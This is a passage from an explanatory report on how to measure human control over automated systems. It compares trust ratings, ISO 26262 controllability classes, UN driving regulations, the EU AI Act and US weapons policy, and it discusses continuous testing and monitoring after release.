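But nobody can use responsivity in a contract yet. Chiou and Lee's team drew up 15 items from their own expertise and grouped them into the five criteria. They searched the literature, found 2,981 titles and marked 315 for full review. They report substantial support for each criterion in the literature, but they had yet to turn the criteria into a scoring sheet and test it on people. The work is a pilot project supported by the US Department of Defense.

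A high responsivity score also wouldn't guarantee human control. A system that prioritizes the commander's goals might override the lookout when the lookout is right. If operators do the scoring, they may credit the machine with more understanding than it has, as drivers in the simulator did.

Supporters of numbers have a strong reply to Humphrey and to Chiou and Lee, which is that somebody still has to make a decision. A commander has to decide whether a new lookout may work tonight's shift, and a buyer has to accept or reject a system. The NATO symposium for which Chiou and Lee wrote their paper ended with a call for robust metrics. Chiou and Lee aren't opposed to numbers, since their scoring sheet would have items and response levels. The commander and the buyer do need some number, but it doesn't have to be a measure of trust.

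### What a trust score can support in a requirement

A buyer should not write "operators shall give the system an average trust rating of at least 5 out of 7". A supplier could meet that requirement with a friendly voice and a reassuring training video, without correcting any errors. The requirement would also count against a system whose operators were rightly wary of it.

A requirement about reliance is better. For the scans, it might be "Reviewers shall reject at least 95% of the software's errors and accept at least 95% of its correct findings." Anna would pass and Ben would fail, although they have the same acceptance rate. Clara would also fail, because she rejects no errors.

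Testing this requirement takes more work than giving reviewers a questionnaire. By the arithmetic used for the lookouts at the base, reviewers would have to catch 59 errors in a row to support a claim of 95%. To meet that many errors, they would have to see about 590 scans if the software is wrong in one case in ten, and about 59,000 if it is wrong in one case in 1,000. The hospital would therefore have to plant errors among ordinary scans, but sparingly, so that reviewers don't become unusually alert.

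Trust ratings are more useful for comparisons within one use case, with the same people and questions. The base could require that lookouts rate the system lower in fog than in clear weather, if tests have shown that it makes more errors in fog. If they rated it the same in both, they probably wouldn't know about the problem. The base could also repeat its test of reliance whenever the average rating moved by more than a point between monthly surveys. Neither rule depends on what a rating of 4 means by itself, so Humphrey could accept both without giving up her doubt.

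## Where do binding rules already measure human control?

Binding rules measure human control mainly in driving. UN vehicle regulations limit how many seconds a driver may look away before the car must warn her, and set how long the car must wait for her to respond before it may stop by itself. The EU's AI Act requires two people to check a match from a remote facial recognition system but sets almost no other numerical requirements for human oversight. The main US directive on autonomous weapons sets none, and a UN conference in November 2026 failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Even the driving rules mostly measure what a sensor can detect, such as where a driver is looking, so a driver can satisfy them while thinking about something else.

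### How many drivers could avoid the harm?

The Berlin panel named controllability as a model for measuring human control. Controllability is a rating in ISO 26262, an international standard on electronic faults in cars. The standard is voluntary, but it comes closer than any of the binding rules to measuring whether people can change an outcome.

Engineers who follow the standard rate each hazard that a fault could cause. They rate its severity (how badly it could hurt somebody), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) and controllability (how likely the driver or other people are to be able to avoid the harm). Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous engineering.

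Automotive IQ's *Car safety* lists four classes of controllability, and Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the standard's 90% figure for class C2. The last column shows the level for a fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation.

| Class | Meaning | Share of drivers who can usually avoid harm | Level required |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all | None |
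| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% | D |

The less drivers can do about a fault, the more the carmaker has to do to prevent it. Suppose a fault in the lane-keeping car could wrench the steering wheel so hard that most drivers couldn't hold it. The carmaker could build the steering to level D, or it could lower the required level by limiting the motor's force so that nearly everyone can resist it.

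In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) applied the standard's early steps to a generic system of this kind for the US road safety agency. They derived 5 safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional safety requirements for this one function of a car. The assessment shows how much detail engineers can work out once they know what a system is for.

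A weakness of the method is that a carmaker can meet the standard with less rigorous engineering if it overestimates how well drivers can avoid harm. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) calls controllability the critical factor in choosing a level, but says the standard doesn't make clear how to build the evidence for a rating. By the arithmetic used for the lookouts at the base, a carmaker would need to see 29 drivers in a row avoid harm to support a claim that 90% of drivers can, and 299 to support a claim of 99%.

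The result also depends on which drivers take part. In an invented example, 97% of attentive drivers can handle a fault, but only 60% of drivers who are looking at a phone can. If one driver in ten is looking at a phone, about 93% of all drivers avoid harm and the fault belongs in C2. If one in five is, the share falls to 89.6% and the fault moves to C3. A feature that tempts people to pick up their phones could therefore make the same fault harder to control.

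The standard also leaves out many dangerous situations. This part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards from malfunctions but doesn't address how well a system performs when it is working normally. It applies if a camera breaks and the car swerves, but engineers need another standard if the camera works as specified and can't see worn lane markings in low sun, even though the driver has just as little time to react.

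### When the driver is still driving

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) is a binding rule for cars that steer and adjust their speed while the driver supervises, like the lane-keeping car. The driver remains responsible throughout. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) oversees this and other vehicle rules, which many countries apply when they decide whether a model may be sold.

The regulation defines controllability as a measure of the probability that people can avoid harm once a hazard arises, but its requirement on controllability contains no percentage. The carmaker must design the car so that the driver can intervene safely at any time, allowing for reaction time, and must describe that design to the approval authority. The regulation does limit the force needed to override the steering to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

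Most of its numbers on human control are deadlines for warning a driver who has stopped paying attention. The table shows the latest times the original version allows if a driver looks away and doesn't look back. The distances assume a speed of 100 km/h.

| Seconds since she looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Warn her to look at the road | 139 m |
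| 8 | Make the warning stronger, with a sound or vibration | 222 m |
| 13 | Tell her to take over the steering immediately | 361 m |
| 18 | Begin to bring itself to a safe stop | 500 m |

Under a separate limit, the car must warn a driver who has let go of the wheel for more than five seconds. It may wait up to five seconds longer if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road.

An approval authority can test these deadlines with a stopwatch, but it is less clear that five seconds is the right limit. In *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, cites a 2006 study that found looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash compared with normal driving. The five-second limit lets a driver look away for more than twice that long before her car has to warn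 her.

That comparison isn't entirely fair because the study predates cars like these, which can keep their lane and must have automatic emergency braking. A three-second glance may be less dangerous in them, but it may also be more common, because a driver with less to do has more time to look around. Researchers would have to repeat the study with assisted cars to find out which effect is larger.

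Drivers could also exploit the way the car measures inattention. A driver counts as watching the road again after looking back for long enough to suit the situation, but the regulation's fixed minimum is only 200 milliseconds. At that minimum, a driver who repeatedly looked at her phone for 4.8 seconds and at the road for 0.2 would never reach five seconds, although she'd be looking away 96% of the time. The drafters anticipated this and require carmakers to have a strategy for repeated short glances. They suggest an immediate warning or requiring a longer look back at the road, but leave the details to the carmaker.

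Deadlines can't address the inattention of a driver who watches the road while thinking about something else. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems detect physical signs of disengagement and can't yet directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged. It also acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the information they get about the car. In terms of HFM-330's six dimensions, the regulation measures parts of the driver's ability to affect the system and the time she has, but not her understanding of the system or the situation.

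The regulation's drafters used different wording for requirements they couldn't easily test. "The system shall" marks a requirement the car must always meet, including in every relevant test. "The system shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which the car can't meet it. "The system shall be designed to" means that an assessor will learn more from examining the design than from testing performance. The warning deadlines use "shall", while the requirements to keep the driver engaged and the car controllable use "shall be designed to". Inspectors can therefore test directly whether the car warned the driver in time, but they have to judge from the design whether the driver could have intervened successfully.

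In January 2026, a UNECE working party endorsed a new version of these rules that would let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways and let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a formal proposal from April that covers such manoeuvres and stronger monitoring of drivers. It also records that Norway's representative had welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the extensions might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. This objection is serious because the rules for automated driving have very different numbers.

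### When the car is driving

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives and the person behind the wheel must be ready to take over. It applies only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text capped speed at 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, which has been in force since January 2021.

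Here the car has to check that the driver is available, but not that she is watching the road. It needs at least two separate signs of availability from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. If it has fewer than two, it must warn her at once, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a "transition demand", which tells her to take over. It must also issue one if she unbuckles her seat belt or leaves her seat for more than a second.

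The car keeps driving after a transition demand. It must make the demand more urgent within four seconds, and if the driver still doesn't respond, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to stop. Unless there is a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre.

In the slowest case, the warning could come 30 seconds after a driver falls unconscious and the demand another 15 seconds later, and the car would then wait at least 10 more before starting to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel about two kilometres in those 55 seconds. The car is supposed to drive safely in the meantime, but the same delay would be unacceptable in a car that needed supervision.

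The two regulations treat the same behaviour differently:

| | Assisted driving (Regulation 171) | Automated lane keeping (Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is driving | The person, with the car's help | The car |
| What the person must be | Engaged | Available |
| What the car checks | Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road | At least two signs that she could take over |
| Longest lapse before a warning | 5 seconds for eyes, 5 to 10 for hands | 30 seconds |
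| A 20-second look at a built-in screen | The car is already stopping | No warning, if she still seems available |

Neither limit would suit the other system. With a 30-second limit, an assisted car at 100 km/h could travel more than 800 metres with nobody watching the road. With a five-second limit, an automated car would warn its driver whenever she read a paragraph, even though people buy these cars so they don't have to watch the road.

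Like HFM-330's sample requirements, Regulation 157 calls for "sufficient time", but it also sets a minimum (the ten-second wait) and a fallback (the stop). Calvert and colleagues cited research in which some drivers took 26 seconds to take over. Ten seconds wouldn't be enough for those drivers, but the car can stop without them. If a problem is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it.

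But stopping isn't always safe. If the car can't change lanes during the manoeuvre, it may stop in its own lane on a motorway. The driver might also take over too soon. The car can hand over control once she has taken the wheel and it has confirmed that she is attentive, for example because she is looking mainly at the road ahead. A driver who has just looked up from a film could pass that check before noticing that the traffic ahead had stopped.

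Some of the regulation's other numbers describe human ability, but they are used to test whether the car can replace a human driver rather than whether a person can control it. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation provides two models to identify which accidents the car is expected to avoid in three types of motorway event. More generally, the car should do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

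### Two people to check a face

The EU's AI Act covers far more uses than either driving regulation. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. High-risk uses include hiring, so the article would cover software that scores job candidates. The manager who uses it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that she may rely on it too much, overrule it and stop it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

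These are good headings for requirements. Article 14 ties the oversight measures to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it doesn't specify how many of the software's mistakes the manager has to catch. That leaves most of the measuring to companies and standards bodies.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. An inspector can check this from the records, but the number of people doesn't measure what they achieve.

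Suppose each reviewer mistakenly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 25. If they make the same mistakes because they are looking at the same blurred photograph, both will still confirm one in five. The word "separately" should stop one reviewer from copying the other, but it doesn't prevent errors caused by the photograph. The two-person check also has a large exemption for police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

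None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, partly because the European technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. Until those standards exist, a company has to decide for itself what counts as effective oversight of its product.

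Aviation guidance also lets the company set the numbers. In its non-binding guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects a company to define when an explanation of the system's output will reach the user, given how urgent the situation is. An explanation that takes ten seconds to read may suit an engineer planning repairs but not a pilot about to land. The guidance can apply to both because it doesn't set a fixed time.

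### "Appropriate" judgment over weapons

The US Department of Defense introduced its directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and updated it in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NASA warns engineers in its checklist not to use the word "appropriate" in a requirement.

The US deliberately left the word "control" out of the directive. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain that the US considers the word misleading and too restrictive because it may suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. A US delegation told the UN talks that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgment, even while controlling every aspect of the weapon. The delegation added that people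 can exercise judgment through automation.

That argument supports control in advance, as with the Goalkeeper system on open water. The directive also sets more specific requirements. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the 2012 version requires weapons to go through rigorous verification and validation and realistic operational testing. A weapon that can't complete an attack as its operator intended should stop or ask for further human input.

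The Pentagon could set numbers for each weapon during testing and may already do so, but outsiders can't check. Firlej and Taeihagh had to rely on public documents, and they note that some military rules, such as the rules of engagement, are classified. Unlike a carmaker, which has to persuade an approval authority, an army largely approves its own systems.

In September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a human rights commission of the US Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported. She questioned whether somebody who supervises several AI systems can recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it does harm. She wanted tests to cover realistic time pressure, whether operators can interrupt the system, and whether investigators can trace its decisions afterwards.

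Mysyshyn and the earlier US delegation agree that pressing a button is weak evidence of human control, but only Mysyshyn's proposals would show whether a particular operator was just pressing a button. Other witnesses thought the military lacked even basic data. Steve Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, asked to what extent the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. The Pentagon's inspector general had reported in May that funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended.

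In the UN talks, drafts from the group of government experts called for something similar, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term most campaigners prefer. But "context-appropriate" becomes a requirement only when somebody describes the context and says what is appropriate there.

The experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called this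 a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that countries hadn't agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately.

Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Numerical requirements would make agreement even harder. A country can accept "context-appropriate" control without knowing whether its weapons comply, but it would notice if a six-second minimum ruled out a missile defence system it already owned.

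Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that the way countries design and use weapons shapes what people come to accept as enough human control. Her clearest example is air defence, which 89 countries operate. Operators often have only a couple of seconds to authorise an attack, and long periods with nothing useful to do can leave them unprepared. Bode says such problems have contributed to air defences shooting down civilian airliners. If she is right, practice in air defence has already set a figure for how long operators get to decide, but nobody chose it as a standard for human control.

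### Why driving has more numbers

The rules with the most numerical requirements cover the narrowest uses. Automated lane keeping is one task on one kind of road, and millions of drivers could repeat it every day under similar conditions. Regulators can therefore agree on what counts as a failure and give every carmaker the same test. Article 14 covers uses that have little in common, and its only firm number applies to just one of them.

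But narrowness can't be the whole explanation. Shooting down missiles from a ship is also a narrow task that crews can practise repeatedly, yet the directive and the UN drafts set no minimum time for the operator. Two other features of driving make a minimum time easier to set. A carmaker can't sell a model in countries that apply the UN rules until an authority approves it, so the authority can insist on a number. A car can also slow down and stop if its driver is slow to respond, which is usually safe, whereas a missile defence system that stops when its operator is slow lets the missile hit the ship.

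The driving limits and classes also measure less than they seem to. The five-second limit applies to the car, which must warn the driver by then, so a car can comply even if the driver ignores every warning until the car stops. The 30-second limit measures whether the driver appears to be awake. Only the controllability classes in ISO 26262 concern the share of people who would avoid the harm, but the carmaker estimates that share, and the standard is voluntary. A regulator could measure control more directly by requiring a takeover test with ordinary drivers, including some who are looking at a screen when the car tells them to take over, and publishing the share who avoid a crash.

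Even a good weapons test might leave out the situation that matters. The congressional commission opened its September hearing with an incident from Iraq in 2004, when two young men in a car were firing a machine gun near a group of American soldiers. The squad leader, Nick Ellison, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Testers could count how often soldiers hold fire in such encounters, but only if they had thought to include a wedding celebration among the test scenarios.

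## What happens when the use changes or was never fixed?

Even a test that included the wedding would apply only to the soldiers, weapons and customs of its time. A metric written for one use becomes outdated when people start using the system differently. A general-purpose AI system may never have had a fixed use to write a metric for. Developers and buyers can confine such a system to tested conditions, leave each buyer to specify its own use, test a sample of uses, or measure what happens after release. All of these can help, but only if somebody notices when the evidence no longer applies.

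### How a good result goes stale

Suppose the lookouts at the military base pass their test in January, correctly identifying 95% of harmless vehicles and 95% of hostile ones. In June, the commander still has a report with those figures, but the lookouts' accuracy may have changed.

Nearly every prompt since January has turned out to be about a delivery, so the lookouts have got into the habit of pressing "no". They would now do better with harmless vehicles and much worse with hostile ones.

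The supplier has also updated the scoring software. A type of van that used to score 61% now scores 72%, so the system attacks it without prompting the lookouts. They still answer the prompts they get as well as they did before.

Attackers who learn that supply trucks score 2% can steal a supply truck. The commander may also have started using the scores to decide which drivers to detain at a checkpoint. The January test measured how well lookouts judge approaching vehicles, so it provides no evidence about whether guards can tell that a detained driver is harmless.

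Weapons that keep learning from new data could change without anybody installing an update. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, researcher Ayeza Areej argues that a certificate covers specified conditions at one point in time, so it becomes less meaningful as the weapon learns. An opponent could also use camouflage, deception or electronic warfare to distort what the weapon observes and influence how it adapts.

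### Why testing has to continue

The Berlin panel argued for continuous verification and validation, because full verification is impossible in an open environment. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification fits the real need. A system would fail verification if a software update broke the rule about doubt. The stolen supply truck is a validation problem, because the system may meet its specification while the attackers drive in.

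Arithmetic supports the panel's claim. Suppose eight conditions matter at the base, such as the weather, the type of vehicle and how tired the lookout is, and each has five possible values. That makes 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. Testing each one once, at a minute per run, would take 271 days without a break. Testing each one 59 times would take about 44 years, and would still cover only the conditions somebody had thought of.

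*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* also acknowledges that nobody can list every driving situation, and calls instead for test cases that cover all the essential scenarios in the design. Carmakers often use classification trees to find these cases. A tree divides each condition into classes, such as dry, wet and icy for the road surface, so that testers can choose combinations systematically.

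The panel's claim doesn't apply to every requirement, though. For example, the base's system has to treat "unsure" and silence as "no", and engineers can check every case because a prompt has only a few possible answers. Continuous testing mainly shortens the time during which people rely on an outdated result, and it doesn't make verification complete. If nobody has attacked the base for a year, its records from that year contain no evidence about how lookouts respond to an attack, so the base still has to stage attacks.

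### Good scores at every step

The problem in a third fictional scenario from the workshop's proceedings, about intelligence, is that no single use case contains the whole decision. A drone labels something it detects, a fusion system (software that combines information from several sources) draws an inference, and a targeting tool produces a plan. People handle the output at each step.

Some invented details show how this can go wrong. One vehicle in ten in the area is a rocket launcher, and the rest are ordinary trucks. The drone labels 90% of launchers as launchers, but also 10% of trucks. Before the drone labels a vehicle, the odds that it is a launcher are 1 to 9. The label makes them nine times higher:

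(1/9) × 9 = 1

The odds are now even, so the label is right half the time. But suppose the label reaches the fusion system twice, once from the drone and once in a report by an analyst who passed it on. If the system treats these as independent reports, it multiplies the odds by nine again, to 9 to 1, and calculates a 90% chance that the label is right when the chance is still 50%.

An intelligence officer then checks whether the inference follows from the two reports, and it seems to. The targeting tool drafts a strike. A planner checks that the weapon suits a launcher and that there are no houses nearby, but the vehicle is a truck.

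Every part could have passed its own test. The drone is as accurate as its supplier promised, the fusion system calculates correctly when the reports are independent, and the plan would be good if the target were a launcher. The officer and the planner might each score 100% on a test of spotting mistakes in the material they are given.

But the analyst, who saw the picture, didn't know that the label would lead to a strike. She may have thought it would lead to a second look, for which a 50% chance is good enough. The planner knew about the strike but never saw the picture. Each person may have had plenty of time for their own task, but the picture was an hour old by the end. No single person had the information, time and authority to decide whether to attack this particular vehicle.

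Boardman and McNeish warn that people can control each system and still lose control when the systems work together, so they recommend a new assessment whenever somebody connects one system to others. For the intelligence chain, testers could feed in pictures of trucks at the start and count how many lead to an approved strike. They could also require every report to include its source, age and original confidence, so the officer could see that both reports came from the same drone.

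*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes something similar for groups of AI agents. Assessors would examine the conditions each agent works in and the channel between the agents, including the messages and tasks they pass on. That channel would be the right place to look for the double counting. The proposal combines the conditions of all the agents, which is sensible when deciding what to examine, but a chain is reliable only in conditions where all of its parts are. If the drone has passed tests in deserts and towns but the targeting tool has passed only in deserts, nobody has evidence that the chain works in towns.

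### When the developer can't list the uses

Engineers could at least write down the whole intelligence chain. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do that, because customers keep finding new uses. An agent makes this harder by choosing its own steps. If a shop owner asks an agent to deal with an unpaid invoice, it might search her files, email the customer or log in to her bank.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists 52 candidate uses in finance, from retail banking to insurance, and predicts that the list will grow. If human reviewers had to meet a single 95% threshold for each use, testers would need 59 runs without a failure per use, or 3,068 in total. Those runs would cover only one industry, one group of reviewers and one version of the model.

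According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), most assessments of algorithms test general properties without considering the conditions of use. For instance, a model's score on a general medical exam doesn't show whether a tired nurse would notice its mistakes.

### Staying inside a tested envelope

The strictest response is to allow a system to be used only within its operating envelope, the conditions for which it has been specified and tested. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers could begin by specifying a bounded mission and permitted behaviour for a military agent. For agents in companies, the envelope in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) includes the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the safety properties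 that must always hold, and the regulations that apply.

A system may be able to do things that fall outside the envelope. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can navigate a crowded hospital corridor but isn't allowed there at certain hours. If it enters during those hours, none of the guarantees that depend on the envelope hold.

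For human control, the envelope also has to include the people involved. An agent that is safe with one trained supervisor may be unsafe when that supervisor must watch twenty agents. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* lists users among the things an envelope should describe, and notes that their roles are often complex and their purpose unclear.

The hard part is noticing when the system has left the envelope. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* says the agent itself should recognise this, then stop, refuse or pass the case to someone else. Suppose a bank's agent gets 10,000 requests a month, 500 of them outside its envelope. If it recognises 90% of those, it still handles 50 requests that nobody has tested it for. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,500, the bank's staff receive 640 cases a month, or about 30 each working day.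 Their control will be nominal unless they have enough time and knowledge to decide those cases.

Some systems can't contact an operator for guidance. Areej's Homeland Security Newswire article describes an AI drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026 and apparently had no antenna for communicating with an operator. A drone like that could at best stop on its own when it encountered something unfamiliar.

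### Leaving the specification to the buyer

A developer can also make whoever deploys the system write the requirements. A hospital, for example, knows its patients, staff and routines much better than a software company does. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work after release between the developer, who watches for changes in the model's behaviour, and the organisation that adopted the system, which checks whether people are using it safely.

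This works only if the developer tells the hospital about updates, so that the hospital can retest, and the hospital tells the developer about new uses, so that the developer can warn against them if necessary. A contract could require both to give notice.

It works badly for small buyers. The shop owner with the unpaid invoice is the buyer, the operator and the author of the specification, which is one sentence long. She won't write acceptance tests, so the developer has to protect her with defaults that suit someone who hasn't thought about control, such as having the agent ask her before it sends an email or moves money.

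### Testing a sample of uses

If testers can't test every use, they can test some of them. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes generating test scenarios from ontologies, which are structured descriptions of the concepts and rules in an industry. A computer could produce thousands of scenarios this way.

If testers pick 50 uses at random and all 50 pass, they can be 95% confident that at least 94% of uses would pass, by the arithmetic used for the lookouts, but the remaining 6% could include the only use that might kill somebody. Sampling uses in proportion to their popularity has the same weakness. For Anthropic's agents, nearly half of such a sample would be software engineering. Testers should therefore pick more of the uses where mistakes are serious or irreversible, even if those uses are rare. They also have to draw a new sample from time to time, because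 customers will find new uses.

### Measuring after release

Measurement after release covers how people actually use a system, including uses nobody predicted. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* compares this measurement to hospitals' regular checks on doctors and scanners, and recommends using the results to revise the requirements for the next version. But organisations often keep their data separate, so a fault that causes one odd case at each of 30 hospitals may look like bad luck at all of them.

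*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes statistical tests for deciding whether the data or the software's performance has really changed since release. The tests are meant to work with few cases that have a confirmed right answer, which matters because doctors may take months to confirm a diagnosis. The method is for conventional machine learning and doesn't yet cover language models or agents, whose output varies from one run to the next and depends on how people phrase their requests.

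The drawback is that people discover the problem when it harms them. That may be acceptable for a coding agent whose user has backups. At the base, the first failure could kill a driver, so the commander has to rely mainly on a narrow envelope and staged tests. For most general-purpose systems, it is sensible to keep irreversible actions inside a tested envelope and monitor the rest.

### Who has to notice?

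Boardman and McNeish give several reasons to reassess a system, including retraining, a new environment or context of use, a change of policy, and integration into a larger system. The table also lists changes in staff and in opponents' tactics.

| Event | Who could notice first | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains or updates the model | The supplier | The system's output on saved cases, then people's responses where it has changed |
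| New operators arrive, or the same ones get more work | Their manager | How quickly and how well they decide |
| The surroundings change, for example because of a new road | Operators and guards | Whether operators still have enough time, and whether the score limits still make sense |
| Opponents try something new | Intelligence staff, or an operator after a near miss | Staged versions of the new tactic |
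| A law, a policy or the chain of command changes | Lawyers and commanders | Whether the requirements are still the right ones |
| Engineers connect the system to another one | Those engineers | The whole chain, from the first input to the final decision |
| Somebody uses the system for a new task | The user, and perhaps nobody else | Everything, starting with a description of the new use |

The last event is the easiest to miss because the commander who starts using vehicle scores to detain drivers doesn't install or break anything, and probably sees the new use as getting more value from the system.

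*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a certificate that ties the evidence to one version of an agent, so the supplier's update would require new evidence but the new checkpoint would not. The certificate could also name the task, the place and the group of operators, and expire after six months, so that somebody would have to check whether all of it was still true even if nobody had noticed a change.

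Operators will often be the first to feel they are losing control. Boardman and McNeish want a way for people to report this, along with misuse and poor performance. But a lookout who admits that the prompts come too fast may fear losing the job, so reports should go to someone other than the lookout's commander. Boardman and McNeish also expect reassessing control quickly during an operation to be "challenging, but necessary".

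### Can anybody afford this?

Repeating every test after every change is impractical, although published cost figures are hard to find. At the base, testing the lookouts' judgement takes at least 118 runs. At six minutes each, that is about 12 hours, so weekly updates would require more than 600 hours of testing a year.

The base can avoid most of that. It could accept updates once a quarter, apart from urgent security fixes, which would reduce the testing to about 47 hours a year. It could also let a computer do the first check. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of old cases and a fresh set from changed conditions. It measures the difference between consecutive versions as the probability that they choose different outcomes for the same request:

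*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* chooses, such as answering or passing the case to a person. At the base, the outcomes would be "ignore", "ask" and "attack". If the new software treats 30 of 1,000 recorded vehicles differently, *D* is 3%. Some of these changes may be improvements, and the testers now know which 30 recordings to check.

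The check can miss changes that matter for human control. If the new version still asks the lookout about a van but highlights the wrong part of the picture, the outcome is still "ask" and *D* doesn't change. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content as well. *D* also measures only the software, so it can't show whether the lookouts have become careless.

Regularly checking people can also take little time. Suppose a hospital plants 20 wrong findings a month among its software's results and investigates if the radiologist reviewing them misses four or more. If she still catches 95% of errors, the hospital will raise a false alarm about once every five years. If her rate has fallen to 80%, it has a 59% chance of noticing in the first month and an 83% chance within two. At five minutes a scan, the checks take 100 minutes of her time each month, plus the work of planting the errors and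 removing them before they affect a patient.

The objection is stronger for a small clinic that wants to use a general-purpose model for twenty tasks. It could share the cost of testing the model with other clinics, but their results wouldn't show whether its own staff catch the model's mistakes. If it can afford to check its staff on only three tasks, it should choose three where a missed mistake could hurt a patient, and not use the model for the other dangerous tasks.
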